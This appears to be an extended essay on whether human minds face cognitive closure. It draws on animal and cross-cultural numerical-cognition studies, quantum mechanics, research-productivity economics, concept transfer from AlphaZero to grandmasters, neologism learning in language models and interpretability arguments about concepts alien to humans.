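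Even this would not prove that the rat understood prime numbers. A rat that avoided even numbers and multiples of three and five would turn correctly at every new junction up to 48. Its first mistake would be at 49, which is 7 × 7. Many people use a similar shortcut, and most of them would probably turn right at junction 391, mistaking it for a prime, although it is 17 × 23.

If the rat failed, the reason might have nothing to do with primes. It would have to know which junction it had reached, and rats may not be able to count that far. City University of Hong Kong's *Can rats count?* (2024) describes an experiment by Yung Wing-ho, Ke Ya and their colleagues in which rats learned to choose according to whether they had heard two sounds or three. The researchers designed the sounds to reduce other clues, such as length, and Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the rats consistently relied on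 number. But telling 23 from 24 is much harder than telling two from three.

A fair test would also include people. Without a hint, they would experience the maze as a series of turns that starts left, right, right, left, right, left, right, left, left, left, right. Many people who know what a prime number is would miss the pattern. They would do much better if someone told them the rule, but nobody can explain it to a rat. So failing the maze does not show that a rat cannot form the concept, because a person who has the concept can also fail by not thinking to use it. Better evidence that rats lack the concept is that they have never shown any sign of multiplication or exact large numbers, which the concept of a prime requires.

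### From other species to humans

Chomsky tells Moro that every organism has a limited range of concepts, and asks why people should be an exception: "are we some kind of angels?" It is reasonable to expect humans to have some limits, since their brains evolved in the same way as other animals' brains. But the argument is weaker than it looks if it only generalises from other species. No other animal can do algebra or write down a theory, so the same reasoning would imply that people cannot either. Since humans are exceptional in the abilities that matter here, we need a reason to think that they are typical in having hard limits.

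Chomsky argues for limits on the grounds that any structure that makes some abilities possible rules out others. The experiments support a mild version of this. The intuitions that help people deal with everyday objects also slow them down in physics, and the expectations that help them learn a language seem to have kept the undergraduates from noticing a simple counting rule. But in both cases, people could learn the idea that their natural way of thinking made harder to grasp.

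Other species may also have fewer limits than we think. A baboon that fails a test may lack the concept, but it may also have misunderstood the task or paid attention to something else. Before Pepperberg's experiments with Alex the parrot, few people would have expected a bird to do so well with numbers. Researchers have overestimated animals too, so experiments need controls against both overestimating and underestimating them.

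The analogy with baboons is most convincing on the question of whether people would notice a limit. A baboon that sees nothing special in a square presumably does not feel that anything is missing, and people with a similar gap probably would not either. Human thought seems complete to us, but that is poor evidence that it is. Human limits are therefore possible, though the analogy does not show how many there are or which subjects they affect.

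### Unthinkable or only difficult

An experiment on closure would need to show that no one can learn a concept, and repeated failures cannot quite show this. Suppose 300 people take a course on a new concept and none of them learns it. We could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar people would succeed. But 1% of the world's population is about 80 million people, and if even one person learned the concept, human minds would not be closed to it.

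Researchers could get better evidence by varying the kind of help they give. If a concept is only difficult, something should help, such as more practice, smaller steps, a diagram or a different explanation. People should keep failing on new examples of an unthinkable concept whatever the teacher tries, even if they can memorise the old ones. Halford's participants performed at chance with five variables, but this no longer looks like a hard limit once they are allowed to use paper. The students of Epun never found the rule about the third word, but a teacher could have explained it in one sentence.

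Four-dimensional space is useful for testing the limits of imagination because mathematicians can check the answers even if nobody can picture the shapes. In 2009 Michael Ambinder and colleagues used virtual reality to show people lines in four-dimensional space and asked them to judge lengths and angles. After very little practice and without any feedback, the participants' judgements took the fourth dimension into account. The researchers thought the participants were using a primitive kind of visual imagery rather than algebra. This suggests that people may be able to partly overcome this limit on imagination, though what they did is far from picturing a tesseract as easily as a cube.

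Ambinder's experiment was possible because people already had the mathematics. A human experimenter could not write the lessons or mark the answers for a concept that no human has. Something else that had the concept would have to set the test, and people would need a way to check that the concept was real and not nonsense.

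## How far tools, notation and other people extend human understanding

People who try to work out an interaction among five variables in their heads do no better than chance, but they can calculate one on paper. Boudry and colleagues think tools can overcome many other supposed limits on human understanding in the same way. Philosophers who argue for cognitive closure usually consider a single unaided brain, whereas scientists work with instruments, notation, computers and each other.

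Instruments turn X-rays and gravitational waves, which people can't sense, into something they can see, such as a shadow on film or a line on a screen. Writing stores far more than anyone could remember. Mathematical models and computers do most of the work of predicting how the climate will change, which no scientist could do in their head. Scientists also use what their colleagues know and what earlier generations found out.

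People can combine these aids too. A gravitational-wave detector uses lasers and mirrors, Einstein's mathematics, a lot of computing and the work of over a thousand people. Since people keep inventing new aids and combining them with old ones, Boudry and colleagues see no point at which the process has to stop.

In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visited Earth 40,000 years ago. They noticed that humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and concluded that humans would never understand curved spacetime or quantum mechanics. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since then. But the aliens could have concluded the same about chimpanzees, and so far they would have been right. The story does not show that people can overcome every limit, since it describes a case where we already know they succeeded.

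### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a problem a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of aids, including future ones, would bring people closer to solving it. McGinn wrote in 2000 that human intelligence would never unravel the mind–body problem. Boudry and colleagues argue that to know this, he would need to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two do not match, which is more than his own theory allows him to know about consciousness. They also quote Dennett, who wrote in 2017 that framing a question "we will never be able to answer" already starts an investigation that might answer it.

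Some problems are beyond any computer. For example, no computer can work out all the digits of the number that Turing defined from a list of machines. Connecting several computers would not help, because one universal machine can simulate them all. If the Church–Turing thesis is true, this limit applies to every computing aid that anyone will ever build. But because it applies to all machines, it is not evidence of a limit specific to human minds.

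A limit that applied only to humans would be much harder to prove because, as McGinn pointed out, someone would have to compare the problem's answer with what human minds can do. The lack of such a proof is therefore very weak evidence against closure.

McGinn says that people will never solve a particular problem, so it is fair to demand that he rule out every way of solving it. Fodor does not need to do this, because he says only that there must be some truths people cannot think, without naming any.

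People who think humans can understand everything have a similar difficulty, because they must show that some combination of aids works for every problem. An endless supply of combinations does not guarantee this. For example, no combination of telescopes and microscopes will detect a sound. People can invent the microphone, but the dispute is about whether they can always invent what they need. Boudry and colleagues accept that inquiry might come to an abrupt end, and say only that it is premature to predict this.

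### Counting without number words

Number words are tools, though most people are too used to them to notice. The Pirahã, about 700 people along a river in the Brazilian Amazon, speak a language that seems to have no number words. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) checked this by showing Pirahã adults spools of thread and asking how many there were. When the researchers began with one spool and added more, everyone called the single spool *hói*. When they began with ten and took spools away, some people used *hói* for as many as six. The word probably means something like "few", so the language may not even have a word for exactly one.

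Before this, the researchers had asked 14 adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools. (Only nine did the last task in the table.)

| What the researcher did with the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Laid them in an even line, parallel to the line of balloons | 54 of 56 |
| Laid them in a parallel line, but in irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
| Laid them in a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
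| Laid them in a line and then covered them | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped them one by one into a cup that the participant could not see into | 12 of 36 |

In the first two tasks, people could put a balloon next to each spool without knowing how many there were. In the other tasks they seem to have estimated, and their mistakes grew with the number of spools. With eight spools, their answers typically varied by one or two.

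Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand that one balloon too many is a mistake, but cannot keep track of an exact large number from one place or moment to another. An English speaker who has counted eight spools only has to remember the word "eight". *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) describes a related experiment in which English speakers who were unable to count matched quantities much as the Pirahã do.

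Caleb Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, reports that he and Keren Madora only partly reproduced these results when they repeated three of the tasks in another Pirahã village. People there also got 24 of 56 right when the line pointed away from them or was out of sight, but only 32 of 56 when it was parallel. Everett suspects that people in the first village had an advantage because Madora had previously taught invented number words there. If he is right, people may need number words even to recognise exact quantities.

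But number words should have helped most in the tasks that require memory, and the two villages did equally well in those. Madora had also used matching tasks in her lessons, so practice at matching may explain the results better than the words do.

Peoples differ in more than their number words, so comparing them is difficult. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided this problem by testing 30 adults from one people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Half could count to between 6 and 20, and half to at least 40. When asked to match the number of objects in a line pointing away from them, people could do so exactly only up to about the highest number they could count to. Someone who could count to ten started making mistakes at eight or nine.

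According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*, people who could not count as high as others were only 70% accurate with more than five pebbles, even when they could pair them off. They could all count to at least six, so mistakes in pairing do not show that a person lacks the concept of exact number.

Pitt and colleagues did not teach anyone to count, and people who count higher may also have had more practice with quantities. But practice alone does not easily explain why people started making mistakes so close to the highest number they could count to. Gibson says in MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers* that the symbols used for counting need not be words, since fingers might work too.

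A short list of number words can be enough for everyday purposes. Awetý, another Amazonian language, has twenty, although an earlier description reported only five or ten. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) tested twelve Awetý speakers on numbers up to twenty. The Awetý speakers did about as well as twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on the tests that required no speech.

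The Pirahã lack number words because of their culture, not their biology, and Everett has no doubt that they would do very well at number tasks if they learned such words as children. An observer who tested only people without number words might wrongly conclude that humans cannot understand arithmetic. But if Frank is right, number words mainly help people remember exact quantities they could already recognise by pairing objects one to one. His experiment is therefore good evidence that notation can extend a concept people already have, but much weaker evidence that it can give them a new one.

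### Calculating what nobody can picture

Quantum mechanics depends far more heavily on notation. Its predictions are extremely accurate but can be very hard to make sense of. In one example, a photon, a particle of light, meets a half-silvered mirror, which lets half the light through and reflects the other half. Ordinary mirrors direct both of the photon's possible routes to a second half-silvered mirror, which has detector A at one exit and detector B at the other.

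If someone blocks one route, the photon hits the block half the time and has a one in four chance of reaching each detector, A or B. If both routes are open and exactly the same length, physicists can arrange the mirrors so that every photon reaches A and none reaches B. Opening the second route therefore stops photons from reaching B, whereas adding the chances for each route would give one half for each detector.

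The calculation is short. Physicists give each route an "amplitude", a number that can be negative and whose square is a probability. For a single route to either detector, the amplitude is ½ or −½, and squaring it gives ¼. When both routes are open, the amplitudes have to be added before squaring:

$$P(A) = \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\right)^2 = 1, \qquad P(B) = \left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\right)^2 = 0.$$

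(Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1, but this example does not need them.)

Anyone can check this sum, but it is much harder to picture what the photon does between the mirrors. If it takes only one route, it is puzzling that the other matters, but if it splits in two, it is puzzling that no detector ever finds half a photon.

Boudry and colleagues argue that physicists can still improve their intuitive grasp of the theory, mainly by comparing it with things they already understand. Water waves are one such comparison, since a crest and a trough can cancel each other out like the two amplitudes at B. Waves also explain much of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that a particle cannot have both a precise position and a precise momentum. A short ripple has no single wavelength, because it is a mixture of many. If $\Delta x$ is the width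 of the ripple and $\Delta k$ is the spread of its wavenumbers (a measure of how tightly packed the crests are), then any wave obeys

$$\Delta x\,\Delta k \ge \tfrac12.$$

Quantum mechanics adds the strange idea that a particle has a wavelength, and that its momentum is $p = \hbar k$, where $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. Multiplying both sides of $\Delta x\,\Delta k \ge 1/2$ by $\hbar$ gives Heisenberg's principle, $\Delta x\,\Delta p \ge \hbar/2$.

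People can also build one comparison on another. Newton explained how planets orbit the Sun by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, and Ernest Rutherford later compared electrons in an atom to planets. Students learn Rutherford's model first and then learn why it fails. Experienced physicists can often estimate a result before calculating it in detail, and can sense that an answer is wrong before they find the mistake. Boudry and colleagues conclude that any limit on understanding quantum mechanics would make progress gradually harder rather than stop it at a definite point.

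Richard Feynman said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics", although he helped develop it and used it expertly. Whether he was right depends on what we mean by understanding. Physicists can explain why no photons reach B, predict what will happen if someone moves a mirror, and say which results would refute the theory. They are doing far more than following rules without knowing what the rules are about. But they do not agree on what an amplitude describes. They can even make the same predictions without amplitudes by using Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probabilities but can be negative.

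Boudry and colleagues treat quantum mechanics as a case where people have representational access but only partial imaginative access. They may overstate the representational access, because if there is a fact about what the photon does between the mirrors, physicists may be missing part of the true theory as well as an intuitive picture of it. But quantum mechanics is still strong evidence that people can make great progress in a subject that bewilders them.

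### Whether a group can understand what no member does

One might object that an instrument extends human understanding only if somebody can understand what it produces. A gravitational-wave detector, for example, produces a graph because physicists can understand graphs. The experiments on counting seem to support this objection. Emma Young notes that an abacus can represent very large numbers without words, but she adds that, according to Pitt's team, people benefit from symbols only as far as they have mastered them.

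Dennett argues that understanding does not have to be in one person's head. He uses "distributed comprehension" to describe a group understanding something that none of its members understands alone. Boudry and colleagues give the example of the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012. The scientific community understands every detail of the discovery, though probably no single scientist does. Dennett thinks people resist this idea because they admire the lone genius "who has it all figured out".

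The discovery of the Higgs boson is a favourable case, though, because somebody understands each part of the work and people can explain to one another how the parts fit together. A detector specialist can tell a theorist how far to trust a signal without explaining all the electronics. The psychologist William James gave a contrasting example in 1890, in which twelve people each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence and nobody thinks of the whole sentence.

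Collaboration should work well for theories that people can divide into parts, as long as somebody can understand how the parts are connected. It would not help much with a theory whose variables all had to be considered together. It also would not help a group grasp a concept that none of its members could form. If McGinn is right that people cannot form the concept of the property that explains consciousness, adding more neuroscientists would not help unless working together changed which concepts they could form.

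Computers are a harder case. Climate scientists cannot follow every step of a simulation, but they know which equations it uses and can test the program on simple cases. That seems enough to say they understand the forecast. If a computer gave reliable forecasts by a method that nobody could explain, people would know what would happen without understanding why. The objection is right about that case, and it may also be right about a computer-written proof that no mathematician can follow.

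McGinn could also reply that his definition concerns what a type of mind can grasp. If a theory were spread across thousands of people and computers, there might still be no human who could grasp it. Boudry and colleagues are more interested in what science can achieve, and for that purpose the limits of one person matter less. But someone who wants to know why brains produce consciousness probably wants an explanation that a person could understand.

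### Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Even if people never hit a wall, they could still get stuck in the swamp. Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum theory, wrote that every advance in science makes the next task harder and increases the need for a division of labour. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure something similar in the economy. They used a simple equation:

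$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}.$$

Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The number of researchers needed has doubled about every ten years. If that continued for a century, it would rise about a thousandfold. The industry could run out of people to hire long before then, so a soft limit can stop progress in practice.

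An article in Asterisk reports similar results for farming. Crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on improving them grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the crop. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites Bloom's estimate that research productivity across the American economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year.

These figures measure percentage growth, which can make the decline look worse than it is. Chip density that doubles every two years grows about three million times from 1971 to 2014, so in absolute terms each researcher in 2014 added far more transistors per chip than one in 1971.

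Other economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted American firms' patents directly and found that the average number of patents for a given amount of research has risen, but that firms' growth, after accounting for their patents, has fallen. According to Asterisk, which describes an earlier version of the paper, firms also produce three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar as in 1977, meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. The article attributes the slower growth to markets that no longer reward the most productive firms as well as they used to.

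Part of the decline may also be temporary. The share of Americans who work in research has tripled since the 1960s, and *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that this has lowered the average ability of researchers by about 49%. This effect should fade once the share stops growing. But it probably explains only part of the decline, because halving average ability accounts for a factor of two, while losing 5% a year from 1960 to 2017 would reduce research productivity by a factor of nearly 20.

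Chips and crops are also only indirect evidence about scientific theories. Studies of "disruptive" papers are more direct. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it was based on. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of disruptiveness in science, technology and the arts, most of which found a decline. Three of its authors had reported the decline in a well-known 2023 paper, but the list also includes studies by critics, one of which found almost no trend between 1995 and 2015 after adjusting for other factors. In one study of 41 million papers, the share that were disruptive fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

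The number of important papers has stayed steady while the scientific workforce has grown much larger, which is roughly what Planck's remark would lead us to expect. But Wu and colleagues list many possible causes, including larger teams and peer reviewers who reject unusual work, and institutions could change both of these. They also list the growing amount scientists must learn before they can contribute anything new. That burden depends on human minds, because people learn slowly and have short careers. A mind that learned faster would be less burdened, but it would probably still make the easier discoveries first and find the later ones harder.

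## Whether people can understand concepts discovered by machines

A machine might be able to test people on a concept that no human has, which other people cannot do. Chess programs have played better than any person since the late 1990s, and some of them taught themselves. If such a program uses ideas that people lack, researchers can try to teach people those ideas and see whether anyone learns them. Success would show only that people can learn those particular ideas. Repeated failure, despite every kind of help, would be better evidence of an inherent limit than anything psychologists have found so far.

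### Ideas people can follow but would not propose

An idea can be new to everyone and still be easy to understand. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) uses the term "cultural alien" for an AI whose ideas are unfamiliar to scientists but understandable. It contrasts this with a "cognitive" alien intelligence, which people can so far only imagine building.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for unfamiliar but understandable ideas. They broke 16,068 papers about language models down into 273 recurring ideas. One statistical model estimates whether three of these ideas would make sense together in a single paper. Another uses the past work of 39,791 authors to estimate whether any group of researchers is likely to combine them. The system scores all 3,353,896 possible trios and picks those that make sense but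 nobody seems likely to propose.

Artiles and colleagues tested the system by rebuilding it using only papers from before 2025 and ranking the resulting 1,143,135 trios. When they ranked the trios only by how much sense they made, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 trios that appeared in papers in 2025. A random 10,000 would have included about 21. But only 29 of the 762 were combinations that no earlier paper had made. When they also favoured trios that researchers seemed unlikely to think of, the total fell to 453 but the number of new combinations rose to 40, about three times as many as chance would give.

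This test is limited because it counts a trio as a success only if researchers thought of it within a year. It is harder to check whether people would have missed the others. People could understand the system's proposals, though. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees gave them the same average quality score as proposals from a leading language model.

Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their system can only recombine ideas already in the literature. It therefore finds theories that people might never discover but could follow if someone explained them, a category that Vlerick and Boudry's two kinds of closure leave out. A machine that did only this would help people search for hypotheses, but we could not learn from it whether any concept is beyond us.

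### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that the program has but people lack.

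AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network turns each position into long lists of numbers, called activations. One of its later layers has 16,384 of them. The search uses the network's output to explore many lines of play and picks the one that looks best. Schut and colleagues focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, chose different moves. They expected these positions to involve ideas the program had learned late in its training.

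For each position, they compared the line that AlphaZero chose with lines that it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the choice, and that this concept corresponded to a fixed set of weights on the activations. If $z_t^+$ stands for the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ for those after $t$ moves of a rejected line, they looked for weights $v$, most of them zero, such that

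$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Suppose there were only three activations, with values (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for the chosen line and (0.3, 0.2, 0.6) for a rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) would satisfy the condition, because they give scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The weights (0, 0, −1) would also satisfy it, because they give −0.5 and −0.6. Schut and colleagues therefore used many rejected lines that branched off at different points to narrow down the possible weights. They also allowed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, by reversing the inequality.

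Most of the candidate concepts the researchers found this way were useless for teaching, so they applied two filters. The teachability filter used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the fully trained program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more after training on these positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

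To filter concepts for novelty, Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from games between grandmasters. In the layer with 16,384 activations, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the positions were about equally varied. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. Passing this test is reasonable evidence of novelty but not proof, because the network learned from its own games and may represent positions of that kind in more detail.

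The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four of the world's best players. The four were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper. Each player worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they attempted four puzzles, studied the lines AlphaZero chose, and then tried four new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

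| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

(The published table has 7 of 15 for the fourth player's final score, but the percentages only fit 7 of 16.)

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. This makes the improvement much less certain, though probably still real.

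The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned only that AlphaZero tends to play strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. They checked for such a general effect in the student network by also training it on random positions. A similar check with the grandmasters would have been very useful, but would have taken even more of their time.

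In one of the puzzles, White can develop a bishop to a sensible square straight away, and the grandmaster chose to do this. AlphaZero first puts the bishop where a black pawn can advance to attack it, then retreats it to the sensible square. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it seems to achieve nothing. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

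Another concept involved playing for space and active pieces while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle, but missed it in a later one because the move seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues think this concept may take more examples to learn.

In both cases, the players knew all the elements of the idea. Good players often provoke a pawn into advancing, and they all know that a queen is sometimes worth sacrificing. But beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and protect the king. Schut and colleagues suggest that such principles affect which ideas people consider relevant to a position. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. This looks like an inductive bias that ranks hypotheses without excluding any.

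### What the filters leave out

The 2023 version concludes that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". This is too general. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another learner had already picked up from examples, so the fact that they understood some of these does not show that people could understand the rest of what AlphaZero knows.

The filter was a sensible way to choose lessons for very busy experts, but it did not measure what people can learn, so we also should not conclude that they could never learn the other 97.6%. Many of those candidates may have been noise or applied to only one position, and others may have been ideas that people already had. The student was also a version of AlphaZero with the same design as its teacher, so it may have found some concepts easy that people find hard, and the reverse.

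A study of closure would have to include concepts that looked unpromising. Researchers could confirm that a concept improves a program's play, then try to teach it to people, giving them unlimited time, different explanations and the chance to see what the program would play in other positions. The five concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve might be a good place to start, but four puzzles before the teaching and four after are far too few to show that a concept is even difficult.

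Chess is also unlikely to contain examples of closure, because every plan consists of moves that a beginner can follow one at a time. AlphaZero can examine far more moves than a person can, and Schut and colleagues point out that this ability can't be transferred to humans. People might be unable to use a plan during a game if it made sense only after examining thousands of lines, which would be an implementational limit in Kukla's sense.

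### Coining words for what models do

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly because they had no words for AlphaZero's concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people generally lack words for machines' concepts. They think that people and machines categorize the world differently, and that familiar words hide the differences. A researcher who finds a part of a network that responds to cheerful text and calls it "sentiment" may forget that it could respond to other things too.

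One objection is that people could describe any machine concept in words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but think the descriptions would often be too long to use. Someone who had to describe a house each time they wanted to mention one would find it hard to talk about houseboats. A new word would help as chunking does, by making a long combination easy to handle. On this view, people would need to coin words in practice even if they could in principle express every machine concept with existing ones.

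Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary without changing anything else in the model. The model represents every word as a list of numbers. The researchers put the new word into requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and adjust its numbers until the model's answers resemble a set of examples. In one experiment, the examples were answers that the model Gemma had rated highly. When the researchers later asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were extremely not "good". Many of its lowest ratings were for refusals to answer.

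In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven more concepts. They also asked the model what each new word meant, then replaced the word in a request with the model's description. An accurate description should have the same effect as the word. The table gives some of the results on a scale where 0% matches the model's normal answers and 100% matches the examples it learned from. A score above 100% means the model went further than the examples.

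| What the word asks for | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average for all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work surprisingly well, given that nobody had trained the model to describe these words. Some of the synonyms Gemma suggested are much stranger, such as "lack" for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms", because they have the same effect on a model but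 people see no connection between them.

The word "lack" shows that models can associate words in ways people would not expect, but the concept it produced was only brevity. The model also gave a poor description of the word that made it use "like" more often, though people can describe that concept in one short phrase. A model's failure to explain a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept cannot be expressed in human language.

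People chose nearly all of these concepts in advance, so the experiments could hardly have discovered one that people lack. One partial exception was a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to an ordinary answer. The researchers can define this concept precisely, but they could not easily tell by reading two answers which one Gemini would rate as more probable. When they used the new word to ask for such answers, the model produced them about 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they gave it a few examples instead.

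A new word can also give people a false sense of understanding, as Hofweber's alien word "wallereanesfsa" might. A word for a machine concept is useful if people can learn to predict when it applies, but is otherwise only a label.

### Explanatory optimism

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks know every number in the network and can repeat any experiment exactly, but they often cannot say how the network solves a problem. Similarly, a person could work through an alien's program on paper while knowing only which symbol to write next.

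Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*) think that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism. According to this principle, people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when those algorithms generalise to cases the network has not seen.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation of a neural network to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its final output. Suppose one child adds 38 and 47 by counting up from 38, while another adds the columns and carries the one. Both get 85. An explanation that said the first child carried the one would predict the child's answers perfectly, but it would be wrong about how the child got them.

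They think there is something to explain because a network can generalise only by picking up regularities, and regularities make short descriptions possible. For instance, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless list of a swinging pendulum's future positions. They argue that understanding is closely related to this kind of compression. A network that had merely memorised its answers would have no such structure to find.

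But a short description may not be enough for people to understand a concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a computer file does not generally help anyone understand it. The rule for updating the squares in Rule 110 fits in one sentence, yet its results can be as complicated as those of any computation. A network could also generalise by combining a very large number of small regularities in a way that nobody could follow as a whole, even though each one is easy to understand.

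Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that attempts to understand networks in this way cannot succeed unless the principle is true. This might be a good reason for researchers to work as if the principle were true, but it is not evidence for it. Similarly, astronomers could not have predicted eclipses if the Moon moved at random, but the evidence that its motion is regular came from their successful predictions.

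### The counting argument for alien concepts

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, take seriously the possibility that explanatory optimism is false. They use "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. If $M$ is the set of distinctions that a model uses, and $H$ is the part of $M$ that people can interpret, then the xeno-representations are $M \setminus H$. They contrast these with the research ideas that Artiles looks for, which people can understand as soon as someone states them.

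Their argument that there is room for such representations goes roughly like this:

1. At any moment, a network is in some state, which is a list of activations. Let $Z$ be the set of all its possible states.
2. Each set of states defines a property, namely the property that exactly those states have.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols, so one could put all possible descriptions in a numbered list.
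4. If $Z$ is infinite, no numbered list can include every set of states.
5. Some properties of the network's states therefore have no finite description.

The fourth step uses Cantor's method. Given an endless series of different states $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and so on, we can define a new property from the list of descriptions. State $z_1$ has the new property exactly when the first description does not apply to it, $z_2$ has it exactly when the second does not apply to it, and so on. The new property differs from every property described on the list in at least one case, so it isn't on the list.

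Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only finitely many states. Every property of those states can therefore be described by listing the states that have it, but most of the lists would be hopelessly long. A network with 30 units, each either on or off, has $2^{30}$ states, or just over a billion. A typical property of these states would take about a billion yes-or-no answers to specify.

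This reasoning is correct, but it applies to almost anything. The temperature in a room can take infinitely many values, if we ignore limits on precision, so temperatures also have more properties than there are descriptions. A thermostat uses only one of them, such as being below 20 degrees. The states of a human brain also have more properties than there are descriptions, but few people would conclude from this that humans have concepts they cannot understand.

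Every property that a real network uses has a finite description, because we can describe it by writing down the network's weights and the rule for reading off the property. For a model with four billion weights, this description would be very long but still finite. Therefore, no real network uses the indescribable properties in the fifth step.

People can write down a description without understanding it. Nobody could read billions of numbers and see what distinction they encode. A network might therefore use a concept that is alien to people even though its description is finite, so the counting argument does not rule out xeno-representations either. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that whether trained models have any is an empirical question.

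Researchers who look inside AI models have so far mostly found familiar concepts, such as truth, refusal or sentiment. But they usually start with a human concept and search for it, or judge what they find by whether they can give it a sensible label. These methods would tend to miss anything that people have no concept for, so the results are only weak evidence that models use only familiar concepts.

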